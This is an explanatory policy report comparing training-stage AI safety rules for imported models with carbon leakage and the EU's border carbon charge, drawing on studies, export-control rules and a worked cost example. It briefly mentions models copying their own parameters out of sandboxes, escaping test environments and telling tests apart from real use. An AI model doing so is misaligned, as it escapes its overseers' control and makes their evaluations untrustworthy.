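# Can safety rules bind AI models trained outside the regulating jurisdiction?

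## Training rules, imported models and the comparison with carbon

A training-stage requirement is a legal duty on how a developer builds and tests an AI model before release. For example, a government might require developers to test an unfinished model for dangerous abilities or protect it from theft. It can impose such duties on companies inside its territory with little legal difficulty, but its residents also use models that companies in other countries built under different rules or none. The regulating state (the state or bloc that sets the requirement) must then decide whether and how to apply the duty to imported models, meaning models trained outside its territory and offered inside it. The exporting state, where the developer trained the model or is based, may disagree.

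Climate policy faced a similar problem earlier. A state that charges its steelworks for their carbon dioxide emissions still buys steel from states that do not, and its own steelworks may lose business to foreign competitors. The EU now charges importers for emissions released abroad. Legislators who want to regulate imported AI can learn much from that experience, though the comparison fails in several respects.

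### How developers build a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages in developing general-purpose models, which can handle many tasks, such as writing text or code. Developers first collect and filter data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer, and test it internally between rounds of refinement until it meets their specifications. Then they combine it with other software, such as a chat interface and a filter for harmful requests,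 and release it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The moment of release can be unclear. A developer can use a model inside its own company before offering it to customers, or never offer it to them at all. Different companies sometimes carry out different stages of a model's development. Developers also keep training models after release, so the version a resident uses may differ from the one a regulator examined. Recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so a rule that covered only pre-training would miss much of what makes a model capable.

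### What a rule can ask at each stage

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives a detailed example of training-stage duties. Independent experts led the drafting, and developers of the most advanced models can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute online edition), signatories assess risk throughout development. They set trigger points in advance, such as a given amount of computing power or a stage of development, and run quick tests when the model reaches one. They must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the market. They also write down what level of risk they would accept, and continue development only if the model stays within it. Otherwise, they add safeguards and reassess before proceeding. This is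 the closest the code comes to a duty to stop. Each signatory sets its own criteria, so how much this rule constrains a developer depends on the criteria it chooses, although it has to justify them to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models.

Other duties concern the laboratory more than the model. Signatories keep a register of every device that stores unreleased parameters, encrypt those parameters, and restrict entry to the data centres. A developer is exempt from the security duties if its model is weaker than one that anybody can already download, presumably because a thief would gain little. Signatories also run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the chance that a model copies its own parameters out. If a model is involved in a serious security breach of this kind, they report it within five days of finding out.

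According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act, developers must also document the training process, the data and the computing power, and give the documents to the AI Office on request. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training, so officials can know about a large model before it is finished.

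A rule on the finished product, by contrast, might require a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and an inspector could check this by making such requests. A training-stage requirement is a process rule, which governs how a company makes something, and the product may show no trace of whether the company complied. *Extraterritoriality* (Kamminga, 2020) gives the example of the US ban on importing fish caught with technology that kills or injures ocean mammals in excess of US standards. Nobody could tell from the fish what technology the crew had used. Similarly, a model gives the same answers whether its developer encrypted every copy or left copies on unguarded laptops. Testers may be able to detect some training measures, however, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests.

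### Three ways into a country

The simplest route is remote access. A resident types a question into a website, or a company's software sends it through an application programming interface (API), and a computer, possibly on another continent, returns the answer. The developer keeps control of the parameters, so it can change the model or cut off a country's users at any time.

By contrast, anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that users can remove safeguards more easily. They can also run the model where nobody monitors it.

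A model can also arrive inside a product, as when a company builds another developer's model into a customer-service chatbot or a phone app. Users may not know whose model it is. The regulating state often has a local business to deal with in these cases, but that business knows little about how the developer trained the model.

EU officials treat all of these as ways of placing a model on the market, which triggers many legal duties in the EU. BCLP's *Racing Towards the August 2025 EU AI Act Compliance Deadline*, a law firm's note on the Commission's guidelines, lists software libraries, APIs, public download hubs, cloud services, chatbots and mobile apps, whether or not the user pays. The routes also overlap, since an app may contain a downloaded model or send each question to a server abroad.

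### Making a rule and enforcing it

International lawyers separate a state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to compel obedience to them (enforcement jurisdiction). The distinction goes back to the *Lotus* case, a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice about whether a Turkish court could try a French national over a collision at sea that had killed Turkish nationals. The judges held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless international law permits it, but they left states much more freedom to make laws about events abroad.

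That freedom has limits. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* describes the modern test as a "genuine connection" between the state and what it wants to regulate. A substantial effect within the state's territory is one accepted connection. The United States and the EU both apply their competition law to foreign companies on this ground, though Kamminga cautions that states disagree about exactly what this effects principle covers. Two states may well have authority over the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for deciding which takes priority.

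For AI, this means a legislature can probably require every developer that serves its residents to have tested its models in a sandbox, wherever the tests took place. But it cannot send inspectors into a foreign data centre without the exporting state's consent, so it has to enforce the rule through domestic measures, such as demanding documents as a condition of sale, fining a local subsidiary, or closing its market to the model.

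### Carbon leakage and the border charge

Carbon leakage is a rise in emissions abroad caused by a climate policy at home. Pirlot (2024), in *Carbon Leakage and International Climate Change Law*, describes two channels. In the competitiveness channel, a carbon price raises costs for domestic producers, so they relocate or foreign rivals expand. In the fuel-price channel, the regulating state burns less coal, oil and gas, so world prices fall and people elsewhere burn more. Policies against leakage aim almost entirely at the competitiveness channel.

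The leakage rate is the rise in foreign emissions divided by the fall in domestic emissions. If a carbon price cuts domestic emissions by 100 tonnes and causes foreign emissions to rise by 25 tonnes, the leakage rate is 25% and global emissions still fall by 75 tonnes. *Addressing Carbon Leakage* (Bonnet and Cosbey, 2024) cites one study that found an average rate of 25% and another that found 13%. A policy increases total emissions only if its leakage rate is above 100%.

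A border carbon adjustment is a charge on imports for the greenhouse gases released in making them, set to match the domestic carbon price. It is meant to remove any cost advantage foreign producers gain from weaker climate policy. The charge is the carbon price multiplied by the emissions per unit of the product and the quantity imported, as Burton, Windorf and Ye (2026) explain in *Border Carbon Adjustments*. At a carbon price of $80 a tonne, an importer of ten tonnes of steel would owe $1,600 if making each tonne released two tonnes of emissions. The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), has applied in its definitive form since 1 January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* page.

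A state could instead refuse entry to any good whose production released too much carbon. Bonnet and Cosbey call this a product standard, although it too concerns how the good is made. A training-stage requirement for imported models would be more like this standard than like a charge, since a developer would either meet the requirement or lose access to the market.

### Where the comparison holds

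| | Carbon in traded goods | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm falls | Emissions affect the climate equally wherever they occur | Some harms cross borders wherever the developer trained the model; others fall mainly on its users |
| Measurement | Tonnes of greenhouse gas per unit of product | No common unit of risk; regulators use capability tests, and computing power as a rough stand-in |
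| Reach of one producer | A plant can supply only what it has the capacity to make | One model can serve users all over the world |
| Cost of another copy | Materials, energy and transport for every tonne | Almost nothing, though running the copy takes computing power |
| At the border | Customs officers can stop and weigh a shipment | No customs officer sees a download or a remote query |
| Evidence of the process | Records from the plant allow a calculation | Some training measures change the model's behaviour; security measures usually leave no trace in it |

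The likeness in the first row is the reason for the comparison. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, and a model that helps criminals attack a hospital's computers is just as dangerous if its developer trained it abroad. In both cases, a state that regulates only its own producers leaves part of the danger unregulated.

The border charge would be hard to copy for AI because there is no unit comparable to a tonne of carbon. Without one, regulators cannot calculate a charge or a leakage rate. Computing power is measurable, but it is an input, and its relation to risk keeps changing. The experts who led the drafting of the EU code warned in their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page that the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which once covered a handful of models, might cover hundreds within a few years.

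If one steelworks in twenty moves abroad, roughly a twentieth of the emissions go with it, but the effect of one AI developer in twenty staying beyond a rule's reach depends on which developer it is and how many people use its model. The effect could be trivial, or it could undo most of the rule's benefit. Developers also don't have to move to avoid the rule, since one that has always worked elsewhere can reach the regulating state's residents on the day it releases a model. More hopefully, a developer that trains one model for every market and secures it properly to satisfy one regulator also makes it secure for users everywhere else.

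Carbon accounting has no counterpart to distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Distillation can transfer abilities across a border even when the teacher model stays where it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in which about a thousand examples were enough to fine-tune a highly capable model.

### Two aims that call for different rules

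A legislator may want to protect residents from a model they use, or to prevent dangers that arise during training abroad, whether or not anyone imports the model. It is easy to confuse these aims in political debate, but a rule that serves one may do little for the other.

If the aim is to protect residents, controlling access to the market works fairly well. Keeping an unsafe model out removes most of the exposure, although some people will still download copies. Regulators could rely largely on tests of the finished model, but these tests are not dependable, so there is still a case for imposing duties at the training stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results before release do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. Evidence about how the developer trained and examined the model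 can partly make up for these weaknesses.

Some dangers arise during training, before the developer has sold anything. Thieves might steal the parameters from a poorly guarded laboratory, or a model might get out of a test environment. Encryption and sandboxes chiefly guard against these dangers. A foreign regulator might not even learn of the risk, because outsiders know especially little about models that companies use only internally. The legal basis for regulation is also weaker. If no residents use the model, the regulating state would have to point to effects that have not yet happened, or to the protective principle, which covers foreign conduct that threatens a state's essential interests. Kamminga considers that principle an uncertain basis because the conditions for using it are ill-defined.

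Closing the market does not remove a danger of this kind. It can only give a developer that wants customers there a reason to accept duties about its laboratory. A developer that trains models for its own use, or sells only elsewhere, would have no such reason, and the regulating state would then need the exporting state's cooperation.

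## What carbon pricing did to the location of industry

The EU's carbon price is the best-studied test of the common warning that companies will leave to escape a strict rule. The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) began in 2005 and applies to power stations and heavy industry that release about 40% of the EU's greenhouse gases (Wang, *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments*, 2025). The EU caps their total emissions and issues permits up to the cap, some of them free. Each year a company must hand in enough permits to cover its emissions. Companies can buy and sell permits among themselves, and this trade sets the carbon price.

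A company might respond by building its next plant outside Europe. If it already has plants on several continents, it might shift production to the foreign ones. Or it might keep its production in Europe and lose customers to foreign rivals that pay nothing for carbon. All three responses belong to the competitiveness channel, but each shows up in different data, which is one reason researchers disagree. The fuel-price channel works through world markets and does not depend on where these companies choose to produce. Carbon pricing can also reduce foreign emissions, because a company that develops cleaner methods for its European plants may use them abroad too.

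### Shifting output inside a multinational

Multinationals should be the quickest to shift production, because they have already paid for plants abroad. In *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) therefore looked for leakage within these companies. They followed 1,122 companies, 261 of them covered by the EU ETS, from 2007 to 2014, using reports to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit that asks listed companies for their emissions by country or region. They calculated the share of each company's emissions that came from Europe. If the carbon price had pushed production out, this share would have fallen faster in the regulated companies than in the others.

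The difference between the regulated companies and the others was close to zero and never statistically significant, even among manufacturers in sectors that the European Commission considered at risk of leakage. The regulated companies cut their European emissions by about 9% compared with the others, and their emissions elsewhere did not rise significantly.

A result like this can mean that the data were too noisy to reveal a shift, so Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated the largest shift that their data could not exclude. It would have accounted for about 14% of the regulated companies' reductions. They could therefore rule out large-scale leakage inside these companies, but not a modest amount.

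Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024), in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*, reached a different result using emissions estimates by location instead of company reports. They located 4,519 African subsidiaries of 776 multinationals that also operated in Europe, mostly in manufacturing, mining and oil, and tracked estimated emissions from 2010 to 2019 in the map square around each subsidiary, about 11 kilometres across. The effective carbon price varies within Europe because of national carbon taxes and differences in coverage. In 2019 it was about €55 a tonne in Sweden and €11 in Germany, so they could compare companies with assets in high-price countries to companies with assets in low-price ones.

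When a company's average carbon price in Europe rose by about €7 a tonne, emissions around its African subsidiaries rose by more than 2%. The increase was larger in African countries with weaker environmental policies. The same companies invested less in Europe while their worldwide investment hardly changed, as one would expect if they had moved some of their operations.

The investment figures, which come from company accounts, are more persuasive than the emissions figures. The emissions database divides each country's total among map squares according to factors such as population, roads and the location of firms, rather than using measurements from factories. A 2% rise around a subsidiary also can't be treated as a leakage rate, because calculating one requires knowing how many tonnes the rise represents and how many the company cut in Europe.

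Total emissions can fall even when some pollution moves abroad. Ben-David, Kleimeier and Viehs (2018), in *Exporting Pollution*, found that multinationals headquartered in countries with strict environmental rules did more of their polluting abroad but emitted less worldwide.

### Losing sales to foreign rivals

A cement maker with plants only in Europe cannot shift output to a foreign subsidiary, but it can lose orders to a foreign rival, and that loss should appear in trade statistics. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, estimated the carbon emitted in making Europe's imports and exports. They tested several measures of how strictly the EU ETS bound each sector and found no evidence that it had caused leakage. Their preliminary results, in *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*,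 put the cost of the carbon in a product at anywhere from 0.1% to 50% of its price, so a lack of variation in costs does not explain the finding.

Other trade data do show some leakage. *Carbon prices, emissions and international trade in sectors at risk*, an OECD working paper, examines cement and steel using evidence from 140 countries. On average, a carbon price increase of one dollar a tonne cut a plant's emissions by 1.3%. By a rough calculation, trade leakage offset about 13% of such cuts.

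Leakage rates vary widely by country and sector. Another OECD working paper, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, gives separate rates for each combination of country and manufacturing sector. The median is about 3%, but the mean is 14% because a minority of combinations have much higher rates, especially those involving small open economies or basic metals.

Companies can also keep their plants where they are and buy carbon-intensive inputs from abroad. Wang measured this with data on 29 European countries and eight emerging economies, including China, India and Turkey. Economic growth can affect both carbon prices and imports, so Wang used only the price movements that followed regulatory announcements. After such a price shock, the share of carbon-intensive inputs from emerging economies rose by up to 0.2 percentage points over about two years, then fell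 back. Companies seem to have used these imports as a stopgap while they adapted. But the rise was similar in sectors that use little carbon and in those that use a lot. Wang attributes this similarity to links between suppliers, though it also leaves some doubt about whether carbon costs caused the rise.

### Moving investment

The owner of a working steelworks has already spent most of the money and will usually keep it running as long as sales cover the running costs. The company reconsiders location when it expands or replaces a plant, so investment should react to a carbon price before output does.

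D'Arcangelo and Galeotti (2022), in *Environmental Policy and Investment Location*, studied where about 4,000 companies under the EU ETS built new plants between 2005 and 2012. They estimated how much each company's plant would emit in every possible country, given its technology and local energy prices, and used that to calculate the expected carbon cost as a share of revenue, after free permits. They then fitted a model of the company's choice of country that included this cost, distance, shared language and the size of the economy.

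Higher carbon costs made a company less likely to build in the EU, especially if the plant would pollute heavily, but the total effect was small. Permits cost about €13.50 on average over the period. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti estimate that Europe would have lost €443 million of investment, or 0.9%, if permits had cost €30.

Unlike research on the earlier, more lenient phases of the EU ETS, *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage* reports that investment and emissions leaked out of the system. It covers multinationals' foreign investment projects from 2013 to 2020, when the EU had tightened the system and made auctions the default way to distribute permits.

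The most complete comparison of channels comes from Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, who reviewed 64 studies of trading systems around the world. They pooled the studies of observed outcomes as follows:

| Channel | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
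| Transfers within a company or group | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Only the interval for investment excludes zero. Because each row contains so few studies, this is only tentative evidence that carbon prices changed where companies invested, and that any effect on trade in goods was too small or too variable to detect. The figures are not leakage rates, and their sizes can't be compared across rows, because the studies measured different things, such as the carbon in imports or the number of foreign subsidiaries.

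### Changes in fuel prices

The fuel-price channel is the hardest to observe. Everyone buys oil at roughly the same world price, so researchers have no unaffected group for comparison, and none of the measurements in the table covers this channel. The evidence comes mainly from models. One modelling study that Chen and colleagues discuss put leakage at 42%. According to that study, extra American coal exports and gas production might push the total above 100%, in which case the policy would raise global emissions.

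Border charges and subsidies to domestic producers do not address this channel. Including fuel exporters in the policy would help more. In other industries, the channel matters only if the rule would noticeably reduce demand for something foreign companies also buy, making it cheaper for them.

### Forecasts and measurements

Models tend to give higher leakage rates than the trade and company data. Across 25 modelling studies, Chen and colleagues found rates from −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. At least some of the difference arises because the two kinds of study count different things. A model can cover a whole economy, including fuel prices, and can hold recessions and other policies constant. A study of company records covers only one of several routes for leakage and has to separate the carbon price's effect from everything else that happened in those years.

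Many models also assume that capital cannot move between countries, so they leave out investment, the channel for which the measured evidence is clearest. Their results depend heavily on their design. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than models of single sectors or fuels.

Across the models in the review, a higher carbon price went with slightly lower leakage. Chen and colleagues do not conclude from this that higher prices are harmless. Most of the models calculate the price from an emissions target, and the price depends on the same features that affect leakage, such as how many countries take part. High prices can also speed up the change to cleaner production.

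### Low prices and free permits

The early European studies tested a rule that was not very strict, though they are often taken to show that strict rules do not drive industry away. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, the permit price fell from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013. D'Arcangelo and Galeotti note that cement and steel makers received free permits for about four-fifths of their emissions.

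Free permits keep some of the incentive to cut emissions, since a company can sell any it doesn't use, but they greatly reduce the bill. Suppose a plant with revenue of €100 million emits 100,000 tonnes a year and permits cost €30 a tonne. It would pay €3 million, or 3% of revenue, without free permits, but only €600,000, or 0.6%, if it got free permits for four-fifths of its emissions. Free permits also reward companies for staying in the EU, because a new plant built elsewhere gets none.

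D'Arcangelo and Galeotti's model suggests that most companies would have stayed in Europe without this protection. When they set free permits to zero, investment in the EU fell by only 0.17%, or between €70 million and €80 million over the whole period. The EU was giving out about two billion free permits a year, worth some €27 billion at the average price, although not all of them were meant to prevent leakage.

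That supports stricter rules, but the model estimates companies' sensitivity to carbon prices from years when carbon was cheap, averaging €13.50. A company that ignores a cost of 0.1% of revenue may not ignore one of 5%. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues think more stringent regulation is more likely to lead to leakage, and they limit their conclusion to "modest differences" in climate policy between countries.

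High carbon prices have been rare, so Misch and Wingender (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, used changes in energy prices across countries and sectors instead. Expensive energy raises a manufacturer's costs much as a carbon price does. Earlier studies of this type, which Dechezleprêtre and colleagues summarise, found that a 1% rise in relative energy prices increased net imports by 0.1% to 0.8%, and only in energy-intensive industries. Energy prices are an imperfect substitute because a company may wait out a spike in gas prices but move if it expects a carbon price to last.

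Companies say they expect to react more in future. BusinessEurope's *What is the effect of the current and future EU ETS* (2025) reports a survey of 120 companies, 91 of them from industries that the EU lists as at risk. They disagreed about the effect of the current carbon price, but a large majority expected it to rise and to discourage them from investing in Europe. BusinessEurope lobbies for employers, and the respondents had an interest in predicting harm, so this is weak evidence about what they will do. The report's point that companies redirect new investment long before they close plants is more useful and fits the research. A study that ends after seven years could therefore miss much of the response.

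Average leakage rates in these studies are far below 100%, so there is even less support for the opposite conclusion, that a country acting alone achieves nothing.

### Conditions that raise or lower leakage

The size of the carbon cost relative to revenue matters more than the price per tonne. For half of the possible EU plants that D'Arcangelo and Galeotti considered, the expected carbon cost was below 0.13% of revenue. The average was about 1%, because a few plants faced far higher costs. When they gave every company the median figure for its industry, the effect on investment disappeared from their results. The same test elsewhere should therefore use each company's own cost and look closely at the worst affected companies. The relevant cost is the difference between complying at home and operating abroad, over the life of the investment. Companies reacted more strongly to carbon costs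 after 2008, when the Commission had made clear that the system would continue.

Trade exposure determines whether a company can pass its costs on to customers. A steelmaker that competes with imports on price cannot easily do so. Local producers are better protected when transport costs are high or customers choose their product for its quality. Chen and colleagues give the example of the European chemical industry, which exports many pharmaceuticals that compete on innovation. To judge the exposure of another industry, one would ask how easily a foreign supplier could serve the same customers and how much they care about price. Moving abroad also saves a company no compliance costs if the rule applies to all products sold at home, rather than only to those made there.

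Companies are slower to leave when they have already spent heavily on plants that they can't move. Wang cites research showing that polluting industries often stay because their plants are expensive, their goods are costly to ship and they benefit from being near related businesses. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a study of German multinationals in which only a small group, with relatively little fixed capital, increased their foreign investment. But plants eventually wear out, and a company can then build the replacement elsewhere. To judge how quickly another industry might move, it helps to know how much of a company's capital is tied to one place and how soon it must be replaced. An industry that renews its equipment every few years could respond much sooner than steel did.

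Coverage is the share of activity that falls under similar rules. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, extending a policy to another 10% of global emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly five percentage points. In one model, leakage through the competitiveness channel fell from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's efforts. Which countries join can matter more than how many, since one large producer outside the rules may be able to replace the lost output.

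Small regulated areas with easy connections to their neighbours are especially prone to leakage. When a group of US states put a carbon price on electricity, power stations in nearby states generated more. China's regional pilot systems charged only about $5 a tonne on average, but companies could avoid even that by moving to the next province, and within about three years they had redirected investment to other regions and abroad. The risk of leakage in another industry depends on whether any place outside the rules already has the workers, suppliers and infrastructure that a company would need.

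## Estimating whether developers would move, withdraw or comply

Most production stayed in Europe under the EU's carbon price, though new investment was more mobile. An AI developer has options that a steelmaker lacks, because it can serve a country without owning anything there. When a state introduces a training-stage requirement, a developer can comply and sell the same model everywhere, or train a separate model for that state. It can also move its training or the whole company to another country, or stop selling in the regulating state.

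Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, who analyse AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, add evasion to these three responses. Some companies stay in the market and break the rule, and the government must then decide whether to spend more on enforcement or tolerate the violations.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method. A developer has worldwide sales of $20 billion a year, a fifth of them in the regulating state. It keeps half of its revenue after the cost of serving customers, so it earns $2 billion a year in profit in the regulating state. It replaces its model every year.

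The duties cost $200 million per model in staff, testing and security, and delay training by two months. Customers keep paying for the old model during the delay, so each month of delay reduces profit by only $100 million worldwide, including $20 million in the regulating state. Training and maintaining a second model for that state would cost $600 million, and moving would cost $3 billion.

In the table, P is the yearly profit from the regulating state, C the cost of the duties, D the profit lost worldwide through delay, and d the part of D lost in the regulating state. S is the cost of a second model and M the cost of moving. The rule applies to every model sold in the state, wherever the developer trained it.

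| Response | Cost to the developer | In the example | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply everywhere | C + D | $400 million | C + D is less than P, and D is less than S + d |
| Train a separate model | S + C + d | $840 million | S + d is less than D, and S + C + d is less than P |
| Move and keep selling | M + C + D | $3.4 billion | Never, since M only adds to the cost |
| Leave the market | P | $2 billion | P is less than both C + D and S + C + d |

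This developer would comply everywhere, even if the duties cost up to $1.8 billion. Its choice is more sensitive to delay. Each extra month costs $80 million more if it delays the worldwide release than if it delays only a version for one state, so a separate model for that state becomes cheaper once the delay exceeds seven and a half months.

The size of the market matters just as much. The developer would leave if the regulating state's market were worth only $300 million a year, because even the cheapest way of complying costs $400 million.

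If the rule covered only training inside the state's territory, a developer based there could escape it by moving. The move would cost $3 billion and save $400 million, but the duties recur with every model, so it would pay for itself in seven and a half years. A developer that rents its chips might be able to shift its next training run to a foreign provider for $150 million, and would then save money immediately. Under a rule tied to sales, the same developer would spend the $150 million and still owe the $400 million.

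Tying the rule to sales does not discourage withdrawal, however. A developer that stops selling in the state saves the $400 million, so its only reason to stay is the $2 billion it would give up by leaving. Withdrawal may not end every duty, though. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the EU's AI Act may cover models that a company never releases publicly, so a developer that kept using a model in its European offices could not assume the Act no longer applied.

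Evasion depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and restrict access to their models (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine for this developer would be $600 million. If that were the only penalty, breaking the rule would be profitable whenever the chance of being caught was below two in three. If the Commission also closed the market for a year, the total penalty would be $2.6 billion, and evasion would be profitable only if the chance was below about 15%. Moving can still be attractive because a regulator may find it harder to check what happened in a foreign laboratory, which would lower the chance of being caught.

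A developer can sometimes avoid most of the cost of delay by releasing the model late only in the regulating jurisdiction. If the two months are spent on an assessment after training, it can sell the model elsewhere in the meantime and lose only $40 million. It cannot do this with duties that slow the training itself, because they delay the model everywhere.

A legislator using this method should count only the costs the law adds. A developer that already encrypts its parameters, for example, pays nothing more when the law requires encryption. The legislator should also calculate these costs separately for each important developer, because an average could hide the fact that one of them would leave.

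### What ties training to a place

The cost of moving is the hardest of these figures to estimate, and it depends mainly on whether the developer has to build new data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the returns on a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and finds that they depend most on how soon the centre starts running. A US centre of this size is worth about $10 billion over its life. Opening a year late would cost its owner about $550 million, compared with $441 million if the price of electricity doubled and $338 million if the centre lost typical state tax breaks.

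Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that getting from project approval to running chips takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. If each year of delay costs $550 million per 100 megawatts, an American developer that built in Germany instead would lose roughly $800 million per 100 megawatts. Training the most advanced models now takes a data centre larger than 100 megawatts, so moving could cost several billion dollars in total. The estimates rely on public data and many debatable assumptions, and the researchers themselves trust the trends more than the individual figures.

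Equipment ties a developer to a jurisdiction less than its cost suggests. Chips and servers account for most of the capital cost of a data centre, but they cost about the same everywhere and owners replace them every three to six years. Each replacement gives an AI developer a natural time to move, whereas the owner of a steelworks may wait decades for one. The developer can't move the building or its grid connection, which are cheaper than the chips but take longer to get.

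The United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing power, and the EU hosts less than 5%. An EU rule could therefore drive away little existing training. It could discourage companies from building data centres in the EU in future, but slow grid connections and permits already do that, and a rule tied to sales in the EU would give them no further reason to build elsewhere.

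### Could an American developer leave?

For developers based in the United States, the government may be a bigger obstacle to moving than the cost. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that the president could easily stop a leading AI company from leaving and probably would. The argument concerns a company that wants to escape American control altogether, perhaps because of restrictive regulation or a quarrel with the government. Such a company would have to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it.

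The president could block much of this without asking Congress. Under US export regulations, shipping controlled chips abroad counts as an export even if the company keeps them. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act also lets the president freeze assets and block transactions involving foreigners in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. The company could hardly leave in secret, because smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time and a leading developer would have to move millions.

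A developer could abandon its chips and start again abroad, but the US government could press chip makers not to supply it and could cut it off from any bank that wants to do business in the United States. Employees would be free to leave, but Redwood doubts they would remember enough to keep up with the companies they had left. Redwood concludes that developers, which have threatened to relocate over proposed regulation before, can't credibly make that threat again.

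The argument is stronger on what the government could do than on what it would do. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, relaxed its policy on selling certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of license applications. Redwood answers this kind of objection by arguing that chip exports earn money for American companies, whereas a developer's departure would take profits and a technological lead out of the country. That seems right, and BIS tightened its controls sharply in November.

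A gradual departure is harder to rule out. Over five years, where a company installs new chips matters more than where its current ones are. It could lease a data centre in the Gulf one year and open a research office in London the next, and no single step would look like an escape. Redwood expects a backlash against this too, citing a Biden administration rule that required companies to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. But the government has since rescinded that rule, so it is doubtful evidence of a lasting policy.

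Intellectual property may also be easier to move than Redwood suggests. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS's November rule removed the export category for model parameters. The president might therefore have to rely on emergency powers to stop a company from sending parameters abroad. And a company could move its headquarters but keep renting American data centres. It would still be within the US government's reach, but a rule written only for US-based companies might not apply to it.

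A sudden departure by one of the largest American developers therefore looks very unlikely, but a slow shift of new capacity abroad is quite possible. This argument applies only to federal rules, because export controls do not stop a company from moving from California to Texas to avoid a state law. Other countries also cannot assume that they could keep their developers in the same way, because few have anything like American influence over chip makers and banks.

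### Chinese training in overseas data centres

Chinese laboratories offer the clearest case of training that moved because of a rule. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting the same chips abroad. Tan (2026) reports in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 chips through a Japanese provider. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used about 2,300 chips in an Indonesian data centre, which is enough to fine-tune an advanced model but far too few to train a new one.

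The companies stayed in China and their engineers sent instructions to machines abroad, so they could move the training without moving staff, headquarters or chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such arrangements could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027 (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*).

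Tan describes these rentals as perfectly legal under US law as it stood in May 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was studying them by August, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention to the gap in the export controls. BIS closed much of the gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said in a press release that the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

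The rule depends on the customer's nationality. According to Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries, or with a parent company based there. BIS's threshold for total processing power applies to linked data centres as well as single ones, so a customer can't avoid it simply by spreading a job across connected sites. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires a licence to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

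The first reports suggest that the chip rule is hurting Chinese developers. Tencent's president told investors that it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the timing of the company's next models. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The same article reports that Z.AI's next flagship model is already late, partly because American companies have made it harder to train on their models' answers, and that the chip rule could push its release into 2027.

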